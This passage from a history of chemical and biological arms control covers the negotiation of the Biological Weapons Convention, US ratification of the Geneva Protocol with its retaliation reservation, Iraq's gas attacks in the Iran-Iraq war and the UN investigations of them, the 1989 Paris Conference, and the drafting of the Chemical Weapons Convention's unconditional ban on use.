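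Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons to the disarmament negotiators in Geneva in 1968, before Nixon's decision. It submitted a draft in July 1969 and revised it in August. Article I of the draft committed each party "never in any circumstances" to engage in biological warfare, and other provisions banned production and possession. This wording ruled out using biological weapons even against an enemy that had used them first, which the Protocol's reservations had allowed.

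The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons and submitted their own draft that September. They argued that a separate agreement on biological weapons would weaken the Protocol and make it easier to leave chemical weapons alone. Announcing the American decisions in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) noted that only Canada had so far backed the British draft, and added American support. In December the UN General Assembly sent both drafts to Geneva in a companion resolution, 2603 B, adopted by 120 votes to none with one abstention.

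The deadlock lasted until 30 March 1971, when the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate on biological weapons alone. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, severely criticizes what followed. Between April and August, American and Soviet negotiators worked out a text between themselves, removing the explicit ban on use, all mention of research, and a role for the UN Secretary-General in investigating alleged violations. When the two governments presented identical drafts on 5 August, no other Western state would co-sponsor the American one. Seven weeks of further bargaining produced a revised text that Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands were willing to sponsor. The General Assembly commended it without changes in December, and states began signing it on 10 April 1972.

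*Biological Weapons Convention* (1972), a collection of documents from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the final Article I, which kept the British phrase "never in any circumstances" but applied it to different acts. Each party undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, or weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Use itself is mentioned only in the preamble, where the parties declare that they are determined to "exclude completely the possibility" that anyone will use such agents as weapons.

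Moscow argued that the BWC should leave out use because the Protocol already banned it, and a second ban might suggest the first was inadequate. But the first was inadequate for this purpose, since dozens of states had reserved the right to disregard it. Sims also blames American haste. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted to finish the BWC so that they could conclude the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which mattered far more to them. It is hard to know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a stronger text, but other governments won improvements in seven weeks, which suggests there was some room to bargain.

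### Why germs came first

The simplest explanation is that governments did not expect to use biological weapons. Most germs take days to cause illness, so they are of little help to an army trying to win a battle. Wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, and an epidemic can spread to the attacker's own troops or to neutral countries. In his statement, Nixon gave the "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons as the reason for renouncing them. Like Sosnkowski's warning in 1925, this reasoning applies to retaliation as much as to first use.

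Biological weapons were dangerous despite their low military value. Pardo reminded delegates in 1967 that a Soviet representative had once accepted a French description of bacteriological weapons as more terrible than the hydrogen bomb. He said that any country able to make vaccines could make germ weapons, and that some of these might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons to countries without modern means of detection. American trials in the 1960s also suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. The weapons had little value mainly to states that already had better weapons, and a ban would also benefit those states by denying everyone else a cheap means of mass killing.

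Nixon reportedly made the same calculation. William Safire, a White House speechwriter, later recalled the president's explanation for giving up germ retaliation: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." If Safire's memory was accurate, the United States had given up only retaliation in kind for a biological attack, which was easy for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads but would have been harder for one with none.

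Governments also cited inspection as a reason for the split. Britain argued that no system could fully verify either ban, but that states could accept the risk for biological weapons because these weapons mattered less in war. Armies had used gas on a huge scale and still kept stocks of it, so states would want proof that their rivals had destroyed theirs.

There are good reasons to doubt that verification was the real cause of the split. If ease of inspection had decided which weapons were banned first, it would probably have been chemical weapons. A militarily useful stock of nerve gas weighs many tons and requires large plants to produce, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample, using the same equipment that makes vaccines. The negotiators also dropped provisions that would have made cheating easier to investigate. Under the final text, a party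 could complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union or any other permanent member could veto an inquiry. Sweden and other non-aligned states tried unsuccessfully to get around the veto.

A better explanation is that governments demanded more verification for weapons they valued more. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without it because they thought a cheat would gain little, but they insisted on it for chemical weapons, which they expected to need if a rival cheated. The United States also wanted to keep the two kinds of weapons separate because a treaty on chemical weapons would have raised questions about its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

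Despite the assumption that nobody would gain much from cheating, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the BWC. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States disputed this but had no right to inspect the site. The treaty had thus removed reciprocity without giving the parties a reliable way to learn whether others were complying.

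### Old reservations and the new ban

When Britain and the Soviet Union ratified the BWC in March 1975, both still had retaliation reservations that covered biological as well as chemical weapons. Each had therefore promised never to possess biological weapons while formally keeping a right to retaliate with them.

In practice the BWC made that right almost unusable, because a reservation to the Protocol did not release a state from its duties under other treaties. If an enemy used anthrax against Britain, Britain's reservation could release it from the Protocol, but not from its duty under the BWC to have no anthrax weapons. Britain could not make them after the attack either, since Article I of the BWC forbids developing or producing them "in any circumstances".

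Some gaps remained. A state may lawfully keep dangerous germs to test vaccines, and Article I does not expressly forbid it to release those germs on an enemy. A defender of such an act would have to argue that the stock still had a peaceful justification and that the state had used no equipment designed for an attack. Both arguments are weak, but the British draft would have ruled them out. A state that had cheated, or had left the BWC, could also cite its reservation to argue that the Protocol did not forbid retaliation.

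Article VIII of the BWC bars any reading of the treaty that would reduce a state's obligations under the Protocol. A government therefore cannot argue that the BWC replaced the Protocol and, by omitting a ban on use, made the use of biological weapons lawful. The article also answered the Soviet worry that a separate treaty on biological weapons would undermine the Protocol.

But Article VIII preserves only the obligations that each state had "assumed" under the Protocol, and a state with a retaliation reservation had assumed a conditional one. The article does not cancel the reservation or make the condition part of the BWC. Because it protects only duties under the Protocol, a government could not reasonably cite it as authority to keep weapons for retaliation. The BWC's ban on possession remained unconditional, while the Protocol's ban on use was still subject to any reservation a party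 had made.

The BWC's parties later narrowed the gap by interpretation. In 1996 Iran proposed adding use to the treaty's title and to Article I. The parties did not amend the text, but their review conference declared that Article I effectively prohibits use. They repeated this in 2006 and also stressed the importance of withdrawing the old reservations. An agreed interpretation carries legal weight, but this one came more than twenty years after negotiators dropped the British draft's explicit ban on use.

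### Tear gas, herbicides and the Senate

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the Protocol in the 1920s, but the army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it, and the full Senate never voted. President Truman withdrew it in the late 1940s along with other old treaties. According to the US State Department's historians, Nixon hoped that renouncing germ weapons would make approval easier.

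The administration could protect its use of tear gas and herbicides with a formal reservation or with a statement that the Protocol had never covered them. A reservation would be clear, but it would imply that the Protocol otherwise banned them. A statement would avoid that admission, but other states might not accept it. *Kissinger to Secretary* (1970), a February memorandum, shows that the Defense Department rejected one option because it would not preserve the American position internationally if the International Court of Justice ruled against it.

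Secretary of State Rogers sent the Protocol to the Senate that August with a reservation keeping the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and a separate understanding that excluded tear gas and herbicides from the treaty. The United States had some support for excluding them. Japan ratified in 1970 on the same understanding. Britain still held, as it had in 1930, that the Protocol covered tear gas in general, but it now exempted CS, the type the Americans were using in Vietnam, on the ground that it was not harmful to humans.

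The administration also tried to reduce the practical disagreement. The *Memo for President Geneva Protocol* (1971), written before the committee's hearings, reported that American forces had stopped destroying crops with herbicides in Vietnam and would finish defoliating forests by about May, when their supplies of Agents Blue and White would run out. The administration promised a full study of tear gas.

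None of this satisfied the committee. Its chairman, William Fulbright, wanted the United States to ratify without "restrictive understandings" or to wait until it could. The committee objected to a legal interpretation that would have left the United States free to use tear gas and herbicides first, but not to the plan to reserve a right to retaliate with nerve gas. It took no action on the Protocol and held up the BWC as well. The BWC could not enter into force without the United States, so the dispute helped delay it for all countries.

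President Gerald Ford's administration reopened the matter in 1974. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the president on such treaties, mediated between the committee and the Defense Department. According to NTI, the committee agreed not to contradict the administration's reading of the Protocol, and in return the administration agreed to renounce the first use of both substances in war as national policy, with limited exceptions.

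Under those exceptions, American forces could use herbicides to clear vegetation on their bases and around their immediate defensive perimeters. They could use tear gas defensively to save lives, for example to control rioting prisoners of war, to rescue a pilot behind enemy lines, or when an enemy used civilians as a screen. They could also use it to protect convoys in rear areas from rioters and terrorists.

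Senators wanted to know whether this promise would last. At a hearing on 10 December, the agency's director, Fred Iklé, acknowledged that no law would prevent a later president from allowing wider use. But Iklé said the policy was "inextricably" linked to the Senate's consent, so a reversal would have grave political consequences and was extremely unlikely. The committee approved both treaties unanimously two days later, and the full Senate approved them on 16 December. Ford ratified them on 22 January 1975. The BWC entered into force on 26 March, and on 10 April the United States deposited its ratification of the Protocol with France.

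### What the American reservation covered

The reservation was narrower than Britain's or France's. It released the United States only from the ban on "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials, or devices", the Protocol's phrase for chemical weapons. The reservation did not cover bacteriological methods, so the United States reserved no right to use germs even if an enemy used them first. This followed the Dutch model of 1930 and avoided the contradiction that Britain and the Soviet Union had accepted. Reserving a right for gas alone also made it difficult for the United States to claim later that it had an unwritten right to retaliate with germs.

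The American reservation also had no parties-only clause, but the Protocol's own text binds parties only toward each other. The United States could therefore have used gas first against a non-party without breaking the Protocol, but Nixon's policy forbade this, and the government held that customary law did too.

The American reservation allowed retaliation only with chemical weapons, but a biological attack could also trigger it. It takes effect if an enemy state or any of its allies "fails to respect the prohibitions laid down in ...", which include the ban on germ warfare. The United States could therefore answer a plague attack with nerve gas. NTI summarises the condition more narrowly, as an enemy's use of chemical weapons. An opponent could rely on the same terms against the United States, again only to use gas. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up chemical retaliation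 once the CWC entered into force.

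## 1980 to 1989: Iraq's chemical war and the Paris Conference

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, and the war lasted until August 1988. Both countries were parties to the Protocol, Iran since 1929 without reservations and Iraq since 1931 with both of the standard ones. Because Iran was a party, only Iraq's retaliation reservation mattered.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024) divides the war into three phases, and Iraq's use of gas changed with each. Iraq had the advantage until 1982, Iran counter-attacked until 1986, and a stalemate followed. Iran sent waves of infantry, including unarmed children, against the Iraqi lines, and Iraq turned to gas to make up for its smaller numbers. In February 1984 Iraq warned the invaders in a press release that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide".

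Iran dates Iraq's first gas attack to January 1981. Independent reports began about eighteen months later, and the attacks increased sharply in the second half of 1983. According to the Wilson Center's *Part I*, the first of a three-part study of chemical weapons in the war, Iraq later declared to UN inspectors that it had used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 600 tons of sarin and 140 tons of tabun between 1983 and 1988, in about 100,000 bombs, shells and rockets. The attacks exposed an estimated 100,000 Iranians to the gas.

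### Iraq's claim that Iran started it

Iraq usually denied using gas. But it sometimes admitted it and said Iran had used gas first, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the treaty talks compiled around the start of 1990 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. If the claim had been true, Iraq's reservation would have released it from the Protocol.

The Iranian Permanent Mission's *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2002) contains several of these statements. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told reporters in Bonn that both sides had used chemical weapons and that "the Iranians started the use". Saddam Hussein told visiting American senators in 1990 that Iraq had thought of making such weapons only after Iran used them at Khorramshahr, early in the war.

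Iraqi files captured by American forces in 2003 contradict this. The Wilson Center's *Part II* reports that Iraqi military intelligence recorded only four Iranian uses of gas before April 1987. All four involved tear gas, and the first was in 1983, years after the fighting at Khorramshahr. Nizar al-Khazraji, a former Iraqi army chief of staff who defected, said he believed Iraq had been the first to use chemical weapons.

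The tear gas does give Iraq a weak legal argument under the literal reading of such reservations that SIPRI had described. Iraq would have had to show that the Protocol covers tear gas and that Iran used it before Iraq used anything worse. Aziz and Saddam made a much larger claim, and nothing in the files supports it.

### What the investigators found

Iran first complained to the UN about chemical weapons on 3 November 1983. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent four specialists, from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland, who reached Tehran on 13 March 1984. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) describes how they found an unexploded bomb near the front, leaking from its fuse. Iranian volunteers removed the fuse so that the specialists could take a sample, which laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified as mustard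 gas. A second sample, which Iranian soldiers said they had collected from another bomb, proved to be tabun, the nerve agent that Germany had held back in the Second World War.

The Secretary-General had asked the specialists whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran, and if so which ones and how extensively, but not who had used them. Iranian witnesses described Iraqi aircraft, but the specialists named no user in their conclusions. Seven more investigations followed.

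| Reported | Findings | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984, from Iran | Mustard gas and tabun in aerial bombs; no finding on who used them | Statement condemning the use, without naming Iraq as the user |
| April 1985, from European hospitals | Mustard gas injuries to Iranian soldiers; no finding on who caused them | Statement that members were "appalled", again without naming a user |
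| March 1986, from Iran | Use by Iraqi forces, mostly of mustard gas | Statement condemning use by Iraqi forces |
| May 1987, from both countries | Further use by Iraqi forces, with civilians among the injured; Iraqi soldiers also injured, cause unknown | Statement repeating these findings |
| April 1988, from both countries | Casualties on both sides, many of them civilians; no finding on who caused them | Resolution 612 in May, addressed to both sides |
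| July 1988, from Iran | More intense and frequent use against Iranian forces | Resolution 620 in August, threatening measures against future use |
| July 1988, from Iraq | A few Iraqi soldiers with limited mustard gas injuries; no proof of an Iranian attack | Resolution 620 |
| August 1988, from Iran | Gas bombs dropped on civilians at Oshnaviyeh in an Iraqi air attack | Resolution 620 |

The 1985 investigation consisted of one Spanish doctor, Manuel Dominguez, examining Iranian patients in Europe. He could confirm only mustard gas but, according to *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*, thought that Iraq's bombs might also have contained hydrogen cyanide.

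The first official finding against Iraq came in March 1986, more than two years after Iran's first complaint. Pérez de Cuéllar wrote that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons in violation of the Protocol, and on 21 March the Security Council's president condemned them for it in a statement. UNIDIR records no reaction from the Council that month, but Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations quotes the statement. Aziz complained that the statement lacked balance and told the Council not to concentrate on "secondary issues".

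A statement by the Council's president has less force than a resolution, and the Council did not adopt a resolution devoted to chemical weapons until May 1988. That resolution, 612, was in one respect weaker than the 1986 statement, because it condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war without naming Iraq and said that the Council "expects both sides to refrain" from using them. On 26 August, six days after the ceasefire, the Council adopted resolution 620, which threatened measures against any future user but also did not name Iraq as the violator.

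Iran attributes this reluctance to "political expediency". Some members wanted an arms embargo on Iran, which was refusing a ceasefire, and a clear finding against Iraq would have made an embargo harder to arrange. Iran is not a neutral source, but its explanation is plausible. Few governments wanted to help a country that had held American diplomats hostage and was trying to spread its revolution to its neighbours.

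### Why nobody settled who was first

To rely on its reservation, Iraq needed to show that Iran had broken the Protocol first. The investigators never examined whether it had. They found Iraqi bombs and Iranian casualties, which proved that Iraq had used gas but not that it had used it first. Testing Saddam's claim would have required a visit to Khorramshahr soon after the battle, but the UN had no procedure for one in 1980. In 1986 a UN team offered to look into Iraq's allegations, but Iraq declined.

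The evidence deteriorated over time. Nerve agents disperse quickly, and the 1986 team had trouble finding physical traces of them. In 1988 Iraq presented 141 mortar rounds that it said its troops had captured from Iran. The rounds were leaking and in poor condition. The UN specialists sampled one and found no mustard gas, only water and a chemical related to mustard gas. They also pointed out that Iraq's own mortars could fire such rounds.

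The dispute over Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq, was the clearest example of the problem. Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had nearly captured it by the night of 15 March 1988, and from the next day Iraqi aircraft attacked it with gas. Iran said more than 5,000 people had died. A Kurdish researcher later compiled the names of at least 3,200 of the dead. On 23 March the US State Department said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons but that Iran might have fired chemical shells too. Six days later a Jordanian newspaper quoted an Iraqi spokesman who blamed Iran for the whole attack, though Iraq had gassed its own citizens, and said that Iraq therefore reserved the right to use chemical weapons against Iranian cities.

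Zanders examined the American claim in *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, a study on his website, The Trench. The claim depended on reports that many victims had died of a cyanide compound, which American analysts believed Iraq had never used. Zanders points out that tabun can release hydrogen cyanide as it breaks down, and that a heavy dose of sarin can produce similar symptoms. Kurdish rebels later seized Iraqi documents, including a military intelligence telex from April 1988 that refers to "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". This evidence is persuasive but became public only in 1995. The UN sent one doctor, who examined patients but did not determine who had carried out the attack.

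An unconditional ban would have made the investigators' task much easier. They would have needed to find out only whether Iraq had used gas, a question they answered in 1986. Iraq's allegations against Iran would have been a separate case.

But Iraq used more gas after 1986, even though both the Secretary-General and the Council had clearly blamed its forces that year. The reservation was probably a minor influence on Iraq's decisions, since Iraq denied its attacks more often than it defended them as retaliation. The reservation gave Iraq an excuse and gave governments that preferred not to act against it a reason to treat the facts as disputed, but the larger failure was that nobody was willing to punish Iraq.

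### Whether Iran could have replied in kind

Iran had not reserved a right to retaliate, but it had a good argument that it could invoke Iraq's reservation against Iraq, which had used gas. It could also have argued that Iraq's breach allowed Iran to suspend the Protocol, or that Iran's reply was a proportionate reprisal.

Under the Protocol alone, Iran's case for using gas in retaliation against Iraqi troops looks fairly strong. The main objection is that customary law might have forbidden any use of gas, even where the Protocol allowed it. UNIDIR reports that by the 1980s most states thought custom prohibited "at least" first use, which doesn't settle whether it also prohibited retaliation, and concludes that Iran's legal position "remains open". Gassing Iraqi cities would have been much harder to defend, because other rules of war protect civilians.

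Iran never formally claimed such a right, although its officials came close. In April 1984 its UN ambassador, Said Rajaie Khorassani, said that Iran could make chemical weapons, and that retaliation could be justified only when "all other means of preventing Iraq are exhausted". A year later he threatened that Iran would use them if the UN failed to stop Iraq. In December 1987 the prime minister, Hussein Musavi, told parliament that Iran was producing chemical weapons, then withdrew the statement within days. By 2002, however, Iran was arguing that compliance with the Protocol is unconditional, which would have ruled out the retaliation it had threatened.

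Zanders thinks Iran's early threats were bluffs, since it probably could not have mounted a significant chemical attack until well into 1987. He thinks they were meant mainly to push the Security Council into restraining Iraq. By 1988 Iraq had more missiles and could reach Tehran. Iranians feared that it would put chemical warheads on the missiles, and Iran would have lost an exchange of gas attacks.

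Iran eventually produced mustard agents. It later declared that it had made 24 tons in 1987 and 1988, had never put them into weapons, and had destroyed them by 1992. The Wilson Center doubts the claim that Iran never put them into weapons, because in 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found Iranian shells and bombs filled with mustard gas.

Analysts still dispute whether Iran used any of it. According to the Wilson Center's *Part III*, Iraqi intelligence recorded six Iranian mustard gas attacks between April 1987 and May 1988, one with phosgene and one with an unidentified gas. Michael Eisenstadt, another analyst, takes these records seriously because Iraqi officers wrote them to inform their own forces, not to persuade foreigners. Zanders replies that a few munitions do not amount to a chemical warfare capability, and that nobody has independently verified an Iranian attack. The two views are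 compatible if Iran experimented with a few mortar rounds late in the war, which seems the most likely explanation.

Iranian officials attributed their restraint to a religious ruling by Ayatollah Khomeini against chemical weapons, the text of which Iran has never published. The ruling may have been sincere, and Zanders reports signs that religious leaders resisted military pressure to retaliate. But for most of the war Iran, like Ethiopia in 1935, had little or no gas to retaliate with.

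### How the Secretary-General acquired an investigation procedure

The UN first tried to make up for the Protocol's lack of verification in December 1980, after the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins and gas in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The General Assembly voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to investigate. None of the three countries admitted the UN investigators, who interviewed refugees in Pakistan and Thailand and reached no firm conclusion.

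In 1982 France and other states proposed a permanent arrangement. Resolution 37/98 D asked the Secretary-General to be ready to investigate, to draw up guidelines with expert help, and to keep a list of specialists and laboratories. The Soviet bloc voted against it. Opponents argued that the UN was neither a party to the Protocol nor its depositary, and that accusing governments would damage the Secretary-General's neutrality. They also suspected that the proposal was a Western propaganda exercise.

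When Pérez de Cuéllar sent the specialists to Iran in 1984, he relied on the humanitarian principles of the UN Charter and the "moral responsibilities vested in his office", and did not cite this resolution. Leaving it out was probably wise, since the resolution had divided the Assembly and Iraq opposed the visit. The specialists then showed that a small team with quick access to a battlefield could produce evidence that was hard to dispute.

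Opposition faded as the missions continued and the Soviet Union came to accept on-site inspection. In 1987 the Assembly adopted resolution 42/37 C without a vote, giving the Secretary-General a new mandate to investigate reports from any member state. The Security Council endorsed this role in resolution 620. Experts from six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote detailed procedures for these investigations in 1988 and 1989.

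The Secretary-General still could not send investigators into a country without its consent. Iran had invited them because it was the victim, but in September 1988 Iraq refused to let them investigate new gas attacks on its Kurdish population, which its defence minister called "an internal issue". In June 1988 the Netherlands had proposed that states agree in advance to admit UN teams, and Britain wanted investigations to begin automatically.

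### The Paris Conference

President Reagan proposed an international conference on the Protocol in September 1988, and France, as depositary, hosted it in Paris from 7 to 11 January 1989. Representatives of 149 states attended. To ensure that every important country came, the organisers agreed beforehand not to single out for blame either Iraq or Libya, which the United States accused of building a chemical weapons factory at Rabta.

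Pierre Morel, the French ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, sent the Paris Conference's final declaration to Geneva with his *Letter dated 27 January 1989 from the Representative of France* (1989). The participants affirm "their commitments not to use chemical weapons" and condemn any use of them. They express concern at "recent violations" that UN bodies had already confirmed, but do not mention Iraq. They also give "full support" to the Secretary-General's investigations and call for a treaty banning chemical weapons to be concluded "at an early date". Negotiators in Geneva were already drafting this treaty, which became the CWC.

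A British minister told Parliament two days later that the declaration contained "an undertaking by all not to use CW", according to Hansard (1989). The text is narrower than that. States affirmed "their commitments", which for dozens of them included a right to retaliate. The Protocol's parties reaffirmed its prohibition "as established in it", and therefore only "as between themselves". The declaration does not mention reservations, so Iraq could accept it without giving up its own, and did so when the conference adopted the text by consensus.

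Some governments went further on their own. Two announced that they were lifting their retaliation reservations. Eleven joined the Protocol, including North and South Korea, and three more said they would. France is the Protocol's depositary, but its totals are inconsistent. Its foreign minister counted 129 parties before the new states joined, while French records gave 121 in July.

The 1925 argument between countries with and without a chemical industry also returned. Western governments wanted to restrict exports of the ingredients for gas. Many developing countries objected that this would hold back their industries and favour states that already had chemical weapons. That May, Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, developed the objection in an article for a specialist bulletin, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1989). He feared a treaty that would divide the world into "responsible"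 countries with stockpiles and "irresponsible" ones without them.

### The link to nuclear weapons

The sharpest disagreement in Paris was over Israel. Iraq, Egypt and other Arab states argued that they could not renounce chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Egypt's foreign minister, Esmat Abdel-Meguid, said that progress on a chemical ban was "tied to the conclusion of a parallel ban on nuclear arms".

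The argument rested partly on deterrence, because a state facing a nuclear-armed enemy would lose its only comparable threat if it gave up gas. It also rested on fairness. Kamal wrote that "mass destruction leads to the same consequences, by whatever means it is executed", and argued that Arab states were under pressure to surrender one option while nobody put equivalent pressure on their neighbour.

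Most other governments rejected the link between chemical and nuclear disarmament. They argued that gas cannot sensibly deter nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive, and that tying different kinds of weapon together had never helped arms control. The separate agreement on the BWC supports the second argument. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France blocked any mention of the link in the declaration.

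The reply worked better as negotiating advice than as an answer on fairness. All four of those governments had nuclear weapons, so they could give up gas without losing their main deterrent. American officials had also linked the two kinds of weapon when it suited them. Supporters of new American chemical weapons argued in the 1980s that, without a good stock of gas, the United States might have to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Egypt, however, had declared that it possessed no chemical weapons, so by its own account it was defending the option to acquire them, not a deterrent it already had.

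The Arab condition differed from the reciprocity conditions in the old reservations. A retaliation reservation depends on an enemy's use of gas, so a state needs it less as its enemies destroy their stocks. The Arab condition depended on Israel's nuclear weapons, so no chemical weapons treaty, however well verified, could satisfy it.

The declaration avoided the dispute with a closing paragraph on "general and complete disarmament", which recalled a UN document of 1978. On 12 January, the day after the conference ended, the Arab League welcomed that paragraph as recognising the link that the four powers had kept out of the text. The disagreement outlasted the negotiations. The Independent's *States sign ban on chemical weapons* reported that most Arab states held back when more than 120 countries met in January 1993 to sign the CWC.

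## 1984 to 1993: how negotiators arrived at "never under any circumstances"

By the time of the Paris Conference, negotiators in Geneva had spent five years on a single draft of the CWC. They called it the rolling text because they revised it at every session, and they kept disputed words in brackets. Its first article would list what each party promised. Negotiators agreed fairly early that nobody should make or keep chemical weapons, but they did not agree until 1991 that a party that still had some could not use them even against an enemy that had used gas first.

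### Why ban use again?

The Conference on Disarmament, the body that drafted the CWC, had three earlier proposals to work from. In UNIDIR's account, the Soviet bloc's draft of 1972 followed the BWC closely and had almost nothing on inspection. A Japanese draft of 1974 would have allowed a partial ban at first and widened it as verification improved. Only the British draft of 1976 expressly banned the use of chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1979 that the treaty should cover development, production and stockpiling, but they left open whether it should also cover use.

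The 1925 Geneva Protocol was an obstacle to banning the use of chemical weapons in the new treaty. It already banned use, but states disagreed about what it covered, so a new ban would force them to settle whether tear gas and herbicides were chemical weapons. They would also have to decide what became of the retaliation reservations, which more than 40 states had made. A smaller obstacle was that some delegations could argue that a treaty which destroyed every chemical weapon did not need to forbid their use. Few relied on this argument, and UNIDIR found it unconvincing.

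Negotiators could have avoided both questions by omitting a ban on use, as the BWC had. But the BWC gave its parties nine months to destroy their stocks, while states with large chemical arsenals expected to need ten years. During those years, a party could have legally owned thousands of tons of nerve gas under a treaty that did not forbid its use.

Delegations agreed in principle that the convention should ban the use of chemical weapons. One chapter of UNIDIR's guide dates this agreement to 1983, and another to 1984 or 1985. The American draft treaty of April 1984 banned use in any armed conflict. By 1987 delegations had accepted most of Article I, but they took much longer to settle the sentence on use.

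| Draft | What Article I provided on use | Related points still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | Agreement in principle to ban it, without agreed wording | What the ban would cover and how it would relate to the Protocol |
| August 1989 | Each party "undertakes not to use chemical weapons" | Old reservations, herbicides, military preparations |
| January 1992 | Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use them | Herbicides, military preparations |
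| June 1992 | The same | None; the brackets and footnotes had gone |

Negotiators disagreed over whether armies could prepare for chemical warfare in peacetime. Sweden wanted to forbid planning and training for it, because a state that kept its troops ready could leave the treaty and rebuild its capability quickly. Critics replied that such training looks much like training to survive a gas attack, so a ban would be hard to verify and might hamper legitimate defence. The January 1992 text (Conference on Disarmament, 1992) still had two versions of the provision in brackets, but by June negotiators had adopted wording close to Sweden's. This made the ban on retaliation more complete, because it also barred governments from keeping forces ready to answer a gas attack with gas.

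Negotiators settled how to treat tear gas and herbicides only at the end of the talks. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which its chairman issued in June, mentions herbicides only in the preamble, as a method of warfare that other agreements and legal principles already prohibit. It lets police use tear gas but forbids it "as a method of warfare". A state with a retaliation reservation to the Geneva Protocol could have cited an enemy's use of tear gas as a reason to disregard the whole Protocol. That use would still be a violation under the draft, but it would not release any state from the ban.

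### Whether the old reservations would survive

A footnote in the August 1989 draft tied its seemingly absolute ban on use to a provision on reservations that nobody had yet written. Some governments, including the United States and France, wanted to keep their retaliation reservations at least until all stocks were gone. They argued that the right to retaliate would deter attacks by non-parties and by parties that cheated.

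Most delegations, from every political group, disagreed. They relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a later treaty generally prevails over an earlier one between states that belong to both. They also thought that a right to retaliate would defeat the purpose of the CWC and create two classes of member, because it would benefit only states that had gas. The Soviet position was less clear, but UNIDIR expected Moscow to keep its reservation if Washington did.

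Part of this argument concerned a seemingly routine article on how the CWC would relate to other treaties. Under one proposal, the CWC would not affect the "rights and obligations" of parties under compatible agreements. Governments that wanted to keep their reservations could read "rights" as including the right to retaliate. The final version, Article XIII, preserves only the "obligations" that states assumed under the Protocol and the BWC, so it does not support a claim that the reservations limit the CWC.

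The rule about later treaties works only between states that belong to both treaties, so it could not by itself protect a country that stayed outside the CWC. A footnote in the January 1992 draft addressed this by recording the understanding that the ban covered use against non-parties. The final text omits the footnote, but "never under any circumstances" is broad enough to include use against non-parties, and the article has no equivalent of the Protocol's "as between themselves".

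### Ten years with weapons still in store

A right to retaliate in kind would be of little use once every chemical weapon was gone, but the ten years in which states would be destroying their stocks posed a problem. Delegations had adopted the principle of "undiminished security", meaning that no state should become less safe by joining, and the pace of destruction could easily violate that principle.

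Suppose one state has 36,000 tons of chemical agent and another has 3,000, and each destroys a ninth of its original stock every year. After seven years, the larger holder still has 8,000 tons and the smaller has 667. France thought a stock needed to be at least 1,000 to 2,000 tons to matter militarily. By that measure, the smaller state would already be disarmed while its rival could still fight a long gas war.

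In 1987 France proposed that every party be allowed a "security stockpile" of this size. A state could keep existing weapons or make new ones at a single factory open to international inspectors, and store them at undeclared locations. It would destroy them in the last two years of the ten-year period. Jean-Bernard Raimond, the French foreign minister, told the Conference that France might acquire such weapons and would use them only in retaliation, in keeping with its commitments of 1925. The plan would have preserved in the new treaty the option to retaliate that France had reserved under the old one, and allowed states to make the weapons needed to do so.

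Almost every other delegation objected to the French plan. The draft required all production to stop as soon as the treaty came into force, but the plan would have let states that had never owned chemical weapons start making them under a disarmament treaty. Delegations thought this would spread the weapons and complicate inspection. President François Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in September 1988 and announced that France had no chemical weapons. He still held to the reasoning behind the proposal, and later said that France would not deprive itself of any type of weapon that other powers held and France could afford.

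France had nevertheless identified a real problem, and other governments looked for a way to solve it without new production. West Germany and Italy proposed that the largest holders destroy their excess in the first five years, so that all stocks were roughly level before smaller holders had to begin. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to reach that point in the eighth year. Comparing stocks was also difficult, because a ton of nerve gas is far more dangerous than a ton of mustard gas, so China proposed a formula that weighted each stock by toxicity.

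On 25 September 1989, President George H. W. Bush proposed to the UN General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union destroy more than 80 per cent of their stocks before the treaty was complete. They would destroy 98 per cent within eight years of its entry into force, provided the Soviet Union had joined. They would destroy the last 2 per cent by the end of the tenth year, but only if every state capable of making chemical weapons had signed.

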